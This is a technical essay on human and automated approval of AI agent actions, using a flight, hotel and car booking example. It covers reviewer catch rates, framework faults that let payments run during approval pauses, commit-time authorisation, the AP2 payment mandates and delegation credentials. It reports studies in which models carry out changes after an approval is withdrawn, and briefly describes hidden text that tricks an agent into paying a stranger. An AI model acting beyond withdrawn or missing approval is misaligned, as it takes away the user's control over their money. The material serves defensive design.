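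Reviewers can also miss harm because a command doesn't always show its effects. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with a different company's model as the reviewer. On 682 coding tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without approval. When the researchers hid the harmful behaviour inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows the reviewer what changed, and keeps or discards the result. It reduced harm to 6.7% in the first test and 7.8% in the second.

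The flight agent can't buy a ticket in an isolated copy of the airline's booking system, but it can fill in the real order, stop before paying, and give the reviewer the airline's final summary. If a seat fee has raised the €600 fare to €640, the summary will show it, but the agent's description of the order might not.

### How supervision changes with experience

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users.

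Experienced users may stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. They may have learned when to step in, but the numbers don't prove that they catch more mistakes. Interruptions would rise even if skill stayed the same, because users with automatic approval have to interrupt to stop a bad action that they could otherwise have rejected. The study, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their taste.

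gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports two more of the study's figures. Some form of human supervision covered 73% of actions, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If a system asked for approval only before irreversible actions, it would ask about once in every 125 actions, far less often than a system that asks about everything. But the share of actions is a poor measure of the share of harm. Buying the flight may be one action in a hundred for the trip's agents, and it accounts for more than half of the money.

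### Required approvals or readiness to intervene

Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* quotes Anthropic as saying that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic thinks it matters more whether people can monitor agents and intervene. The low catch rates and the number of users who switch approvals off support this view. An automated reviewer checks the fiftieth action as carefully as the first, so the user is free to deal with the few cases that need a decision.

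However, intervening works only if the user notices in time. A payment can go through in a second, and people watching agents often miss quick actions. An approval gate holds the payment until the user approves it, so it protects them even if they were looking elsewhere when the request arrived, though they may still approve carelessly.

The user may also know things that no reviewer can. Most of the violations that Yang and colleagues studied were of rules that nobody had written down. Someone who sees a flight landing at 1 a.m. may realise only then that they don't want to arrive at night. Stating rules at the start helped all three automated reviewers a great deal, but people can't list every preference in advance. A good approval screen lets them discover one they missed before they pay.

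Failures in automated review are arguably easier to fix than those in human review. When a company corrects a weakness in its automated reviewer, every customer benefits, whereas it can't correct the habits of a million users. But this uniformity also helps attackers, because a trick that gets past the reviewer once may work against every customer until someone notices.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether to require approval for every action. Anthropic itself writes that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and it recommends that people check important changes to live systems. In the example trip, an automated reviewer could check every booking against the user's dates and price limits, and the user could approve the whole trip once, just before the flight purchase. A later section covers whether the law requires a person to oversee an agent.

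### Auditing the reviewers

A company that relies on approvals should check whether they work. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, how long they take to decide, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. A low rejection rate or a very short response time may mean that reviewers are approving without reading.

One person's rejection rate is hard to interpret. With the figures used earlier for the flight, an attentive user would reject about 7% of bookings but still have a 24% chance of approving 20 in a row. A low rate can also mean that the agent makes few errors. The rate is more useful across thousands of customers, especially if it falls while the agent's error rate stays the same.

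Experiments give some support for using response times to judge how carefully people review. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed one. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent checking. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that counted only clicks and keystrokes could therefore mistake its most careful reviewers for idle ones. A user who approves a request within one second almost certainly hasn't read it, but one who takes five minutes may simply have been away from the screen.

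Asking people how sure they are helps even less, because participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it.

Planted test cases directly measure how often reviewers catch errors. A travel company could occasionally show a customer a flight with the wrong date and record whether they approve it. The system must never book the flight, and it should tell the customer about the test immediately afterwards. Customers should agree to the tests in advance, because a company that secretly shows them false bookings gives them a good reason to distrust the real ones. The tests should also be rare, because frequent tests would take up customers' time and make them more alert than usual.

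If customers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. One traveller won't book enough trips for a useful estimate, so the company has to combine results from many customers. It should plant different kinds of error, including cumulative violations such as the passport number in the itinerary. It should also count how many correct bookings people reject, because a customer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

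Automated reviewers need the same tests, but these should also include actions that might bypass the reviewer, such as the file edits that auto mode never examined. Each case should be repeated, because a reviewer may not give the same answer twice. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's reviewer judge the same 24 forbidden actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A company that ran the test only once could have reported a miss rate as low as 42% or as high as 67%.

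## Making a pause or a rejection hold

If a user spots the wrong month on a ticket and clicks "reject", the system must then not buy the ticket. The user also assumes that the agents bought nothing else while the user was deciding. Software can buy the rejected ticket or make other purchases during the pause, even when the user and the AI model do everything right.

### Instructions and credentials

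A designer can write "don't pay for the flight until the user approves" into the payment agent's instructions, or keep the card details in a separate program that pays only after checking for an approval. With the instruction alone, the agent can still pay at any time, and the rule holds only while the model remembers it and has up-to-date facts. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the person who approved an action used to hold the login needed to carry it out, whereas now an agent often holds the login while the person reviews the action somewhere else.

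Current models follow a clear "no". *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 customer-service cases each, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions and completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. Because each model faced only 100 rejections, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

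Models do much worse when an approval changes after they have read it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, told five models that they could make a change only while its approval and the conditions for that approval still held. Partway through each task, the approval or one of its conditions changed. The table shows how often the models completed the task with an unauthorised change.

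| Model | No signal | Received a notice | Could check the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests. The "no signal" column overstates how badly the models did, because in 22 of the 36 cases they had no tool that could have revealed the change. In the other 14, rereading the records would have revealed it, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of those.

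Notices clearly help, but a user can withdraw an approval just after the agent last checks it, so the service that carries out the action has to check it too. When Santos-Grueiro had the services do this, they refused every unauthorised change, regardless of the model's interpretation.

### Four guarantees

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out what people reasonably expect from the pause, reject and cancel functions in agent software:

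1. No action that needs approval runs between the pause and the decision.
2. A rejected action never runs.
3. Each action runs at most once, even if the workflow pauses and resumes.
4. Once the user has confirmation that the work has stopped, no further action takes effect.

An action "runs" when it passes its commit point. During a pause, the flight agent may fill in the airline's order form but may not send the payment.

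Software developers rarely put all these guarantees in writing. Khan infers them from function names, documentation and advice to developers, and so describes any failure as a mismatch with what users expect, which may or may not be a bug.

### A hotel charge while the flight awaits approval

Suppose the coordinating agent starts two branches at the same time. One asks the user to approve the €600 flight, and the other has the payment agent charge €450 for the hotel. The user's screen shows that the trip is waiting for approval, but the software has paused only the flight branch, so the hotel charge goes through while the user is still reading. If the user then rejects the flight, they have already paid for a hotel they won't use. They can get the €450 back if someone cancels in time, but it is too late for a refund if the trip starts tomorrow.

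Khan tested for this fault in six frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. The tests were tiny workflows with no AI model, so any failure came from the framework. Each test recorded exactly when an action took effect and how many times.

| Framework | Parallel action ran during the approval pause | Earlier action ran again after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes |
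| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before the action | Not tested |

In all five frameworks that offered approval before an action, a parallel branch could act while the user was still deciding. The tested version of CrewAI, the sixth framework, asked for human input only after a tool had run, so it had no pause before the action for a parallel branch to bypass. All six frameworks could also let an action finish after a cancellation, which the section on stopping covers.

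The repeated action in the last column is the double payment mentioned earlier. When LangGraph resumes after an approval, it restarts the interrupted step from the beginning. If that step pays a hotel deposit and then pauses for approval of the flight, it can pay the deposit again once the user approves. LangGraph's documentation describes this restart. The three frameworks without the problem record finished work and don't redo it.

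In LangGraph, a pause for approval holds back later actions but not those scheduled in the same step as the approval gate. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows, each with one gate. All 577 actions in the same step as the gate ran during the pause, while none of the 694 that came after the gate or in a later step did. A designer can therefore keep the hotel charge from going through during the pause by placing it after the flight approval, though less work will then run in parallel.

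#### How often models trigger it

The fault matters only if an agent asks for several actions at once. To find out how often that happens, Khan ran each of four models 300 times across three tasks known to provoke it. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs (18%).

| Model | Runs in which an action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
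| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

Every time a model requested the actions together, the framework let one of them run. In a separate test, the length of the pause made no difference, so the user couldn't have prevented this by responding faster. But the test workflow always put the consequential action on a branch beside the pause, so the 18% mostly measures how often these models make parallel requests on tasks chosen to encourage them, and isn't an estimate for real products.

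In more ordinary work, the models usually made such changes one at a time. On retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents, GPT-4o and Claude often looked up several things at once. But GPT-4o made two or more changes at once in nine of the 52 turns in which it changed anything, and Claude never did.

That is reassuring for a customer-service agent with one refund to make, but less so for an agent arranging a trip with three bookings. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as releasing software and telling colleagues about it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may behave differently, but a model that usually requests actions one at a time isn't guaranteed to do so.

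It's also unclear how often this has hurt anyone. Khan found 13 public reports of related faults, mostly repeated work and mishandled approval requests, but none in which a user complained that a parallel action had run during a pause. The problem may be rare, or users may not notice it or may not blame the tool for it.

### A gate outside the framework

One fix is to run actions strictly in sequence. Khan built another, a small separate program called SoundGate that every action must pass before it takes effect. SoundGate holds an action that needs approval until a decision arrives, and refuses actions that the user has rejected, that have already run, or that belong to a cancelled job. The framework can still start the hotel charge too early, but SoundGate holds it. With SoundGate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs.

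In a small test of 20 customer-service conversations, the gate released all 20 approved changes and added about a thousandth of a second to each. Connecting it to a Python framework takes a 22-line wrapper, but finding every tool that needs the wrapper in a large system is more work.

The protection depends on several conditions:

- Every action has to go through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect the car agent's booking tool, that tool can still book without approval. The operating system can block network connections to anything but the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error.
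- The designer has to mark which actions need approval. SoundGate would release the hotel charge immediately if only the flight carried that mark.
- Each action needs an idempotency key that stays the same when the workflow repeats the action.
- The gate has to verify that a decision really came from the user or someone acting for them.

SoundGate can't recall a payment it has already released, so the system still needs a way to compensate for mistakes discovered later. Other agents keep reading and planning during a pause, and their plans may depend on facts that the user's decision will change.

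### What exactly the user approved

A log entry such as "user approved flight" isn't enough to authorise a purchase, because it doesn't identify the flight, the price or what the user saw. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose storing each approval as a record that software can compare with the pending action. A separate program, which they call a commit adapter, holds the credential and acts only if four conditions hold:

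1. The workflow passed through the required kind of approval on the path it actually took.
2. The decision used the policy version and the records that the system fixed at the start of the transaction.
3. The action is identical to the one the reviewer approved, including any edits the reviewer made.
4. If the system reuses an earlier decision or applies an automatic rule, the conditions for doing so are met.

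The approval record also includes a copy of the evidence, such as the airline's offer as the user saw it. If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action, and the system may have to request a new approval.

The evidence for this design is preliminary. A program that checks approval paths classified all 999 artificial workflows correctly, but Bindschaedler and colleagues made those workflows themselves. They also replayed 271,035 records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions to see when a system could skip a review. One rule skipped review for short translations that looked low-risk, but the original reviewer had decided differently in about 63% of the additional cases it skipped. A valid approval record proves only that the action matches the decision, which may be a poor one.

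Santos-Grueiro makes a similar proposal, called commit-time authorisation, in which the service checks, at the moment an action takes effect, that the approval is still valid and covers that exact action. Santos-Grueiro's study found 17 published faults, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the approval never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. Thirteen of the 17 faults were in one product, so the count doesn't show how common the problem is.

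Commit-time authorisation also requires a single approval to pass every check. Suppose the user approves a €600 fare that includes a suitcase. The airline then removes the suitcase, and the user approves the new offer but soon withdraws that approval. A program that runs each check separately across all approvals might find that one is still live (the first) and that one matches the current offer (the second, which was withdrawn). It would then buy a ticket that the user no longer wants.

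### When the fare rises after approval

The user approves the €600 flight at 22:00. At 22:20 the fare rises to €640, and a minute later the flight agent tries to buy the ticket. The program that holds the card details compares the approval with the order.

| | Approved at 22:00 | Order at 22:21 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Buy one ticket for this flight | Buy one ticket for this flight | Yes |
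| Recipient | The airline | The airline | Yes |
| Price | €600 | €640 | No |
| Evidence | Offer for €600 with a suitcase | Offer for €640 with a suitcase | No |
| Policy version | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The program refuses the purchase, and the coordinating agent asks whether the user will pay €40 more. If the user had approved "up to €640", the purchase could go ahead, but only if the system compared just the relevant facts. A system that compared the whole offer would still refuse, because the airline had changed the meal. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a change to a field the agent had never read similarly blocked several otherwise valid actions.

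The check and the purchase also have to happen as one operation. If the program checks the fare at 22:19:59 and pays a second later, it can miss a change in between. The best protection is to state the highest acceptable price in the order, so that the airline rejects the order if the fare is higher. If the airline doesn't support this, a €600 limit on the card payment would stop a higher charge.

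The approval can change at the last moment too, and the airline has no access to the user's approvals. When one service records approvals and another carries out the action, Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation, which permits one exact action, works once and expires after a short time. The service carrying out the action accepts the reservation and makes the change in a single operation. However, a reservation can outlast the approval. If it's valid for ten seconds and the user changes their mind after two, the purchase can still go through during the remaining eight. A very short lifetime can cause requests to fail. In one test with 16 requests at a time, almost none finished when reservations lasted a tenth of a second, while all those for separate targets finished when reservations lasted ten seconds.

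A refusal at the commit point does not have to end the job. Santos-Grueiro tested LangChain, which resumes an approved action without rechecking the facts. Across 23 runs in which something changed during the approval, it carried out all 28 pending changes without valid authority. When a recheck was added, the system refused all 28. In the 20 runs that used the larger models, the agents then reread the current facts and made 19 authorised changes. The checking program took on average less than a millisecond longer than a simpler one with the same rules, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

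A designer can also prepare for a refusal by naming an approved alternative in advance. In a coding test, the instructions named a separately approved test server as the fallback if an agent lost permission to publish to the live system. Three models switched to it in 11 of 12 runs. In the trip example, the user could approve a second-choice flight along with the first.

Conditions attached to an approval need the same check. Deng and colleagues had a user approve a bank transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then left too little money to meet that condition. In all 12 such runs, the framework Agno made the transfer anyway. A traveller who says "book it if I still have €500 left afterwards" would have the same problem.

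### Checking every path in advance

A workflow can have a working approval gate and also a second route that bypasses it. Suppose a flight booking normally goes from search to approval to payment. A developer later adds a branch for sold-out flights that finds a replacement and sends it straight to payment. Tests of the normal route would not reveal the problem.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds such routes before anyone runs the workflow. The program treats the workflow as a map of steps and connections, removes every step in which a person decides, and looks for sensitive actions that are still reachable from the start. In this example, it would find that the payment is still reachable through the branch for sold-out flights, and would report that route to the developer.

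Agentproof's structural tests took about a tenth of a second on a map with 5,000 steps. Agentproof found no human step in ten of 18 sample workflows, but Xavier and colleagues wrote the samples themselves and deliberately included faults. Some of the ten may not have needed a human step anyway.

By default, Agentproof identifies human steps in LangGraph by their names, so it can miss one called "manager sign-off" and raise a false alarm. It could presumably also mistake a step called "human-readable summary" for a human one and miss a real problem. Its result becomes outdated if the agents add steps or connections while they work, as a coordinating agent that plans freely may well do.

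Even a gate on every path doesn't guarantee that a rejection stops the action. Deng and colleagues ran parts of 59 public n8n workflows, once with an approval and once with a rejection. Four carried out the action after the rejection, although all four had passed a check that a gate was present. Three did not check the answer. The fourth correctly followed its rejection branch, but that branch recorded the item as "Approved".

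Approved actions can also get lost. In the same study, CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions because, after certain pauses, it saved the approval but didn't put the action back in the queue. Google's Agent Development Kit dropped one of two approved cancellations in all nine runs in which the user's two answers arrived together, but handled them correctly when they arrived separately. This is awkward for a coordinating agent that collects several questions into one message, as recommended earlier, so the designer should check that each answer reaches the right action.

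A useful test therefore runs every gate twice, once with a yes and once with a no, and checks the airline's or hotel's records after each run. The usual measures of success aren't enough. When Santos-Grueiro withdrew approvals during τ-bench tasks, the models made 13 unauthorised changes, and the official scoring gave all of them full credit because it compares only the final database with the expected one.

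### When nobody can approve

An approval request may go unanswered because the user is asleep or the approval service has crashed. If refusal is the default, the agents don't act without an answer. Khan recommends this for irreversible actions, because a gate that lets everything through when it fails offers no protection when it's needed. In tests, an action did not run if SoundGate was unreachable, and after a crash and restart the gate still refused to release the same action twice.

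A request can also wait too long, so Khan adds a timer that rejects an action if no decision arrives by a deadline. The rejection is final, so a later approval has no effect. This prevents a user who clicks "approve" in the morning from buying a flight offered the night before, but the agents have to ask again if the user still wants the flight.

Refusing by default when the user doesn't answer can cost money. With the earlier invented figures, the approval gate on the flight saves a net €10.63 per booking. If the fare might rise by €40 before the user wakes up, refusing by default is cheaper on average than buying without approval only if the chance of that rise is below about 27%.

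I would still make refusal the default for the flight, because the agent usually can't estimate the chance of a price rise that well, and the user asked to make the decision. Users who would rather risk an unwanted purchase can authorize it beforehand, for example at up to €600 if they haven't answered by 23:00.

Refusal by default suits steps that commit the user to something, but not steps that limit a loss, such as cancelling the hotel before its free cancellation period ends. The user should permit loss-limiting steps in the original mandate, as with the car cancellation discussed earlier.

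A central gate also creates a new point of failure. If a travel company's gate went down, bookings would stop for all its customers at once. Backup copies reduce that risk. When Khan shut down the main one of three copies, another took over within 1.9 seconds and kept the record of completed actions. All three ran on one computer, so the test is weak evidence of how backups would handle the failure of a whole data centre.

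## What the user's consent covers as tasks are passed on

A program can refuse a €640 ticket only if it has a record of what the user permitted. For the example trip, that permission may begin as one sentence: "Book me a flight, a hotel and a car for the conference, 3 to 6 May." The sentence doesn't include price limits or acceptable airlines. The user also can't give permission on someone else's behalf, such as the hotel's permission for software to use its website.

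### Four permissions behind one booking

| Permission | Who can give it | Example from the trip | Possible result if it's missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to contract | The user | The flight agent may accept the airline's terms | The user disputes the contract |
| Authorisation of a payment | The holder of the card or account | The payment agent may charge €600 to this card | The bank has to refund the charge |
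| Permission to process personal data | The person the data describes, or the law | The hotel agent may pass on the guest's name | The company breaks privacy law |
| A service's permission for agents to use it | The service | The hotel accepts bookings from software | The hotel blocks the agent or sues its maker |

**Authority to contract.** Neither the EU nor the US treats software as a legal person, so an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, and people and companies are responsible for what it does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. In the US, the federal E-SIGN Act protects contracts formed by "electronic agents" if the law attributes the software's action to the person being bound. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which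 49 states have adopted, such a contract can be valid even if nobody reviewed it. The EU's Electronic Commerce Directive requires member states to allow electronic contracts, but national law decides whether a particular user is bound. The EU's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases wouldn't help the traveller, because it doesn't cover flights, or hotels and rental cars booked for fixed dates.

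**Authorisation of a payment.** Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. Online payments usually also require strong authentication that ties the approval to an amount and a payee, which suits purchases the user approves in person better than those an agent makes while the user is away. The EU institutions reached political agreement in November 2025 on a new Payment Services Regulation, which is due to replace these rules. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. Lawmakers wrote these rules with people in mind, and how they apply to software isn't settled, so a user who gives an agent their card details may not get a refund if it buys the wrong ticket.

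**Permission to process personal data.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for processing personal data, and consent is one of six. The hotel needs the guest's name to perform the booking contract, so it doesn't have to ask for consent. Information about a disability is health data and usually requires explicit consent. The US has no general federal privacy law, but around 20 states have their own. Many require companies to get consent for sensitive data but only to offer an opt-out for some other uses.

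**A service's own permission.** EU law doesn't generally oblige a business to accept its customers' agents. In a 2015 case between Ryanair and the price-comparison company PR Aviation, the EU's Court of Justice held that a website's owner may use a contract to restrict how others use its data, even if database law doesn't protect that data. Banks are an exception because they must give licensed payment services access to an account when the customer consents. To block agents, US businesses rely on their terms of service and sometimes on anti-hacking laws, which Amazon has tried to use against the AI company Perplexity.

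Blycha and colleagues point out that technical protocols can show that an agent was technically authorised, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly granted its authority. They propose a registry that links every agent to a legal person, but list testing it in practice as an open question.

### From the user's sentence to a signed mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open set of rules for purchases by agents that Google announced in September 2025. It deals with the first two permissions, authority to contract and authorisation of a payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay. The credential provider (the company that supplies the user's payment details), the card network and the merchant's payment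 processor all check it.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate states the limits that a future order must meet, and a closed mandate covers one specific order. Suppose the user asks for a flight at 22:00 and then goes to bed. AP2 assumes that one shopping agent both searches and buys, so the steps are as follows:

1. The agent repeats the request back to the user: "One seat on 3 May, at most €600, from Airline A or Airline B, bought before 08:00?"
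2. Once the user agrees, the agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and an expiry time.
3. A "trusted surface" displays the limits, confirms the user's identity, for example by fingerprint, and signs both mandates. This screen has to run on ordinary software, with no language model involved.
4. The agent finds a suitable flight for €600, and the airline sends a signed offer with the details and price.
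5. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate. Both contain a hash of the offer, a short code that changes if anything in the offer changes.
6. The credential provider compares the closed payment mandate with the user's limits and issues a payment token for this purchase.
7. The airline compares the closed checkout mandate with its offer and the user's limits, then starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
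8. The airline and the payment processor return signed receipts.

If the offer were for €640, the credential provider would refuse it in step 6, even if the agent no longer had a record of the limit. It would also refuse to pay the hotel deposit demanded by text hidden in a listing, because the stranger's account isn't on the user's list of merchants. AP2 requires ordinary code to make these checks, so a cleverly worded message can't get a model to skip them.

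But a manipulated agent could still choose the worst flight within the limits. An attacker who reached the agent before step 2 could also get a false merchant into the draft, and the user would have to spot it on the screen in step 3. Even without an attacker, a valid signature could cover the wrong dates, because AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should work out what the user wants.

#### What the limits can express

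| Limit | Flight mandate | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One seat on any of three listed flights | Airline |
| Merchants | Airline A or Airline B | Airline |
| Price ceiling | €600 | Credential provider |
| Payment method | The user's credit card | Credential provider |
| Expiry | 08:00 | Both |

Purpose is the hardest of these to check. Nobody at the airline can check that a trip is for a conference, so "business travel only" has to be rewritten as dates, places and prices before it can limit the agent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines two limits for open checkout mandates, one on merchants and one on items. The agent lists acceptable items by identification number, which works for a pair of shoes but less well for "any morning flight". To allow any morning flight, a designer can define a new type of limit, with its own data format and checking rule.

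AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. In an example from the documentation, an open mandate for a pair of trainers is valid for one hour, and the agent uses it 19 seconds after it is created. A flight agent waiting overnight for a lower fare needs a longer expiry, which also gives an attacker more time to misuse the mandate.

The item limit doesn't allow one open mandate to cover several checkouts, so the trip needs separate mandates for the flight, hotel and car. With ceilings of €600, €450 and €120, the agents can spend at most €1,170. If the user adds €50 of leeway to each ceiling, the agents can spend up to €1,320 without breaking any single limit. A user who wants flexible prices but a fixed total needs someone to add up the payments. The credential provider is well placed to do this if all three payments go through the same card, because it can refuse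 the last payment if it would exceed the total.

An agent could also try to use one open mandate at both airlines. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting the mandate again until it has received a rejection. But the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker won't follow that rule, so the credential provider should also refuse a second payment under the same mandate.

In one variant of the protocol, the company that provides the agent signs the mandate with its own key instead of the user's. The mandate then shows that the company vouched for the user's approval, which is weaker evidence if the user and the company later disagree about what the user approved.

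#### Purchases with the user present and absent

The first version of AP2 concentrated on purchases with the user present. Version 0.2 covers both cases.

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | One order at its final price | Limits that the order must meet |
| Who signs the order | The user | The agent, with the signed limits attached |
| What others check | That the order is the one the user signed | That the order also meets every limit |
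| Main risk | The user approves without reading | The limits allow an order the user wouldn't have chosen |

When the user is present, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job, because the user sees and approves the final order. Buying with the user present suits the non-refundable flight. The hotel is better suited to buying while the user is absent, since a poor choice costs nothing if the user notices in time to cancel.

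The merchant can also require an absent user to return and approve the final order. It can do this by returning an error when the request is too vague for it to be sure of meeting the user's needs. The credential provider can do the same, so either can add an approval step that the coordinating agent left out.

If the user disputes a purchase, the mandates and receipts show what the user approved and what the airline and the payment companies received. AP2 does not settle the dispute. If a flight met every limit and was still wrong, the law and the payment companies' rules decide who pays.

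#### What rival protocols do differently

AP2 covers authorisation, and another protocol, such as Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), has to handle the rest of the purchase. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the mandates apply only if both the business and the agent's platform support them. A shop may therefore accept orders from agents without checking the user's signed limits.

IMDA also lists OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, developed with the payment company Stripe, and Alipay's Agentic Mobile Protocol. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, which dates from AP2's first version, describes OpenAI's protocol as a direct link between a language model, a merchant's checkout and a single payment system. That is presumably simpler to set up but gives the user and merchant less choice of payment provider. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is mainly for showing a merchant that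 a request comes from a genuine agent. An agent could pass that check and still buy a ticket for the wrong month, because the check doesn't cover what the user asked for.

These differences may shrink. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, announced work on common standards for agents, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. According to its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, its groups on agents' identity and payments will evaluate both and develop them further, so the details of AP2 may still change.

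### Passing on less authority than the delegator holds

The example trip depends on one shopping agent delegating to another, which AP2 doesn't yet cover. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often lose or widen the user's limits when they pass on work. Signed credentials can prevent the widening if each one is narrower than the one it comes from.

Suppose a delegator may take any action in a set A, spend up to B and act until time T. For each sub-agent i, the credentials should satisfy

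Aᵢ ⊆ A,  Tᵢ ≤ T,  and  B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ ≤ B

The first condition limits a sub-agent to actions its delegator may take, and the second ends its authority no later than the delegator's. The third limits the sub-agents' combined budget. Without it, a coordinating agent with €1,170 could give three sub-agents €1,170 each. None of them would have more authority than their delegator, but together they could spend €3,510.

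For the payment agent, the authority could narrow like this, with invented durations:

| | Coordinating agent's mandate | Payment agent's credential | Token for the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The trip of 3 to 6 May | Paying for the trip's three bookings | Paying for one flight offer |
| Actions | Search, reserve and pay, through sub-agents | Pay | Pay once |
| Payees | Suppliers the user accepts | The chosen airline, hotel and car firm | The airline |
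| Ceiling | €1,170 in total | €600, €450 and €120 | €600 |
| May delegate | Yes | No | No |
| Expires after | 24 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |

The flight agent doesn't appear in the table because it needs no authority to pay. It can search and fill in the order, then pass the airline's signed offer to the payment agent. IMDA says one advantage of using several agents is that the designer can set each one's tools and permissions separately.

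An AP2 mandate contains one agent's key. If the user's mandate names the coordinating agent, the payment agent can't use it unless the coordinating agent shares its secret key, and then nobody could tell which of the two had paid. It's cleaner to have the user sign a mandate that names the payment agent. The coordinating agent can still draft the mandate and request the payment, but it can't pay. The drawback is that the designer has to choose the paying agent before the user signs.

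#### Research on authenticated delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving a service three credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and records what the agent may do. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards many websites already use to let one service act in another without the user's password. The paper also proposes translating limits written in ordinary language into access rules that a person can inspect.

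Existing standards can record longer chains. Under OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a 2020 standard, a program can trade its token for one that names both the user and the program now acting for them. The new token can also list earlier programs in the chain, which helps investigators afterwards, but services must ignore those programs when deciding what to allow. The server that issues each new token therefore has to make sure that token is narrower than the last.

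*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014), from researchers mostly at Google, describes a credential that any holder can restrict, for example to "this airline only", and pass on without a central server. The new credential's signature depends on both the restriction and the previous signature. The coordinating agent passes on only the new signature. The sub-agent can't work out the old signature from the new one, so it can't remove the restriction.

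None of these methods can check whether the coordinating agent chose sensible limits. If it gives the hotel agent €45 instead of €450, the credential is properly narrower, but the hotel search fails. That mistake does less harm than granting €4,500, which the rule wouldn't allow.

#### Tracing a payment back to the user

Suppose the user finds an unfamiliar charge of €600. The user can trace the charge from the payment token to the closed payment mandate, which the payment agent signed, and from there to the limits the user signed at 22:00. The receipt shows which offer the airline accepted.

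The trace works only if each agent has its own key. If all five sub-agents use the user's airline login, the airline's records show only that the user logged in. A complete chain of signatures identifies the agent that paid, but a different agent may have made the mistake. For example, the flight agent may have given the payment agent an offer for the wrong date, so the system also needs a log of the messages between agents.

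### Unclear, missing and withdrawn consent

#### Broad permission or frequent requests

A user who travels often could approve flights of up to €600 each for a year and get no further requests. That limit applies to each purchase, so ten wrong tickets could cost €6,000 without exceeding it. The permission also needs a limit on the total or on the number of purchases. If the user is instead asked three times per trip, 20 trips a year would produce 60 requests, enough to make approval fatigue a concern.

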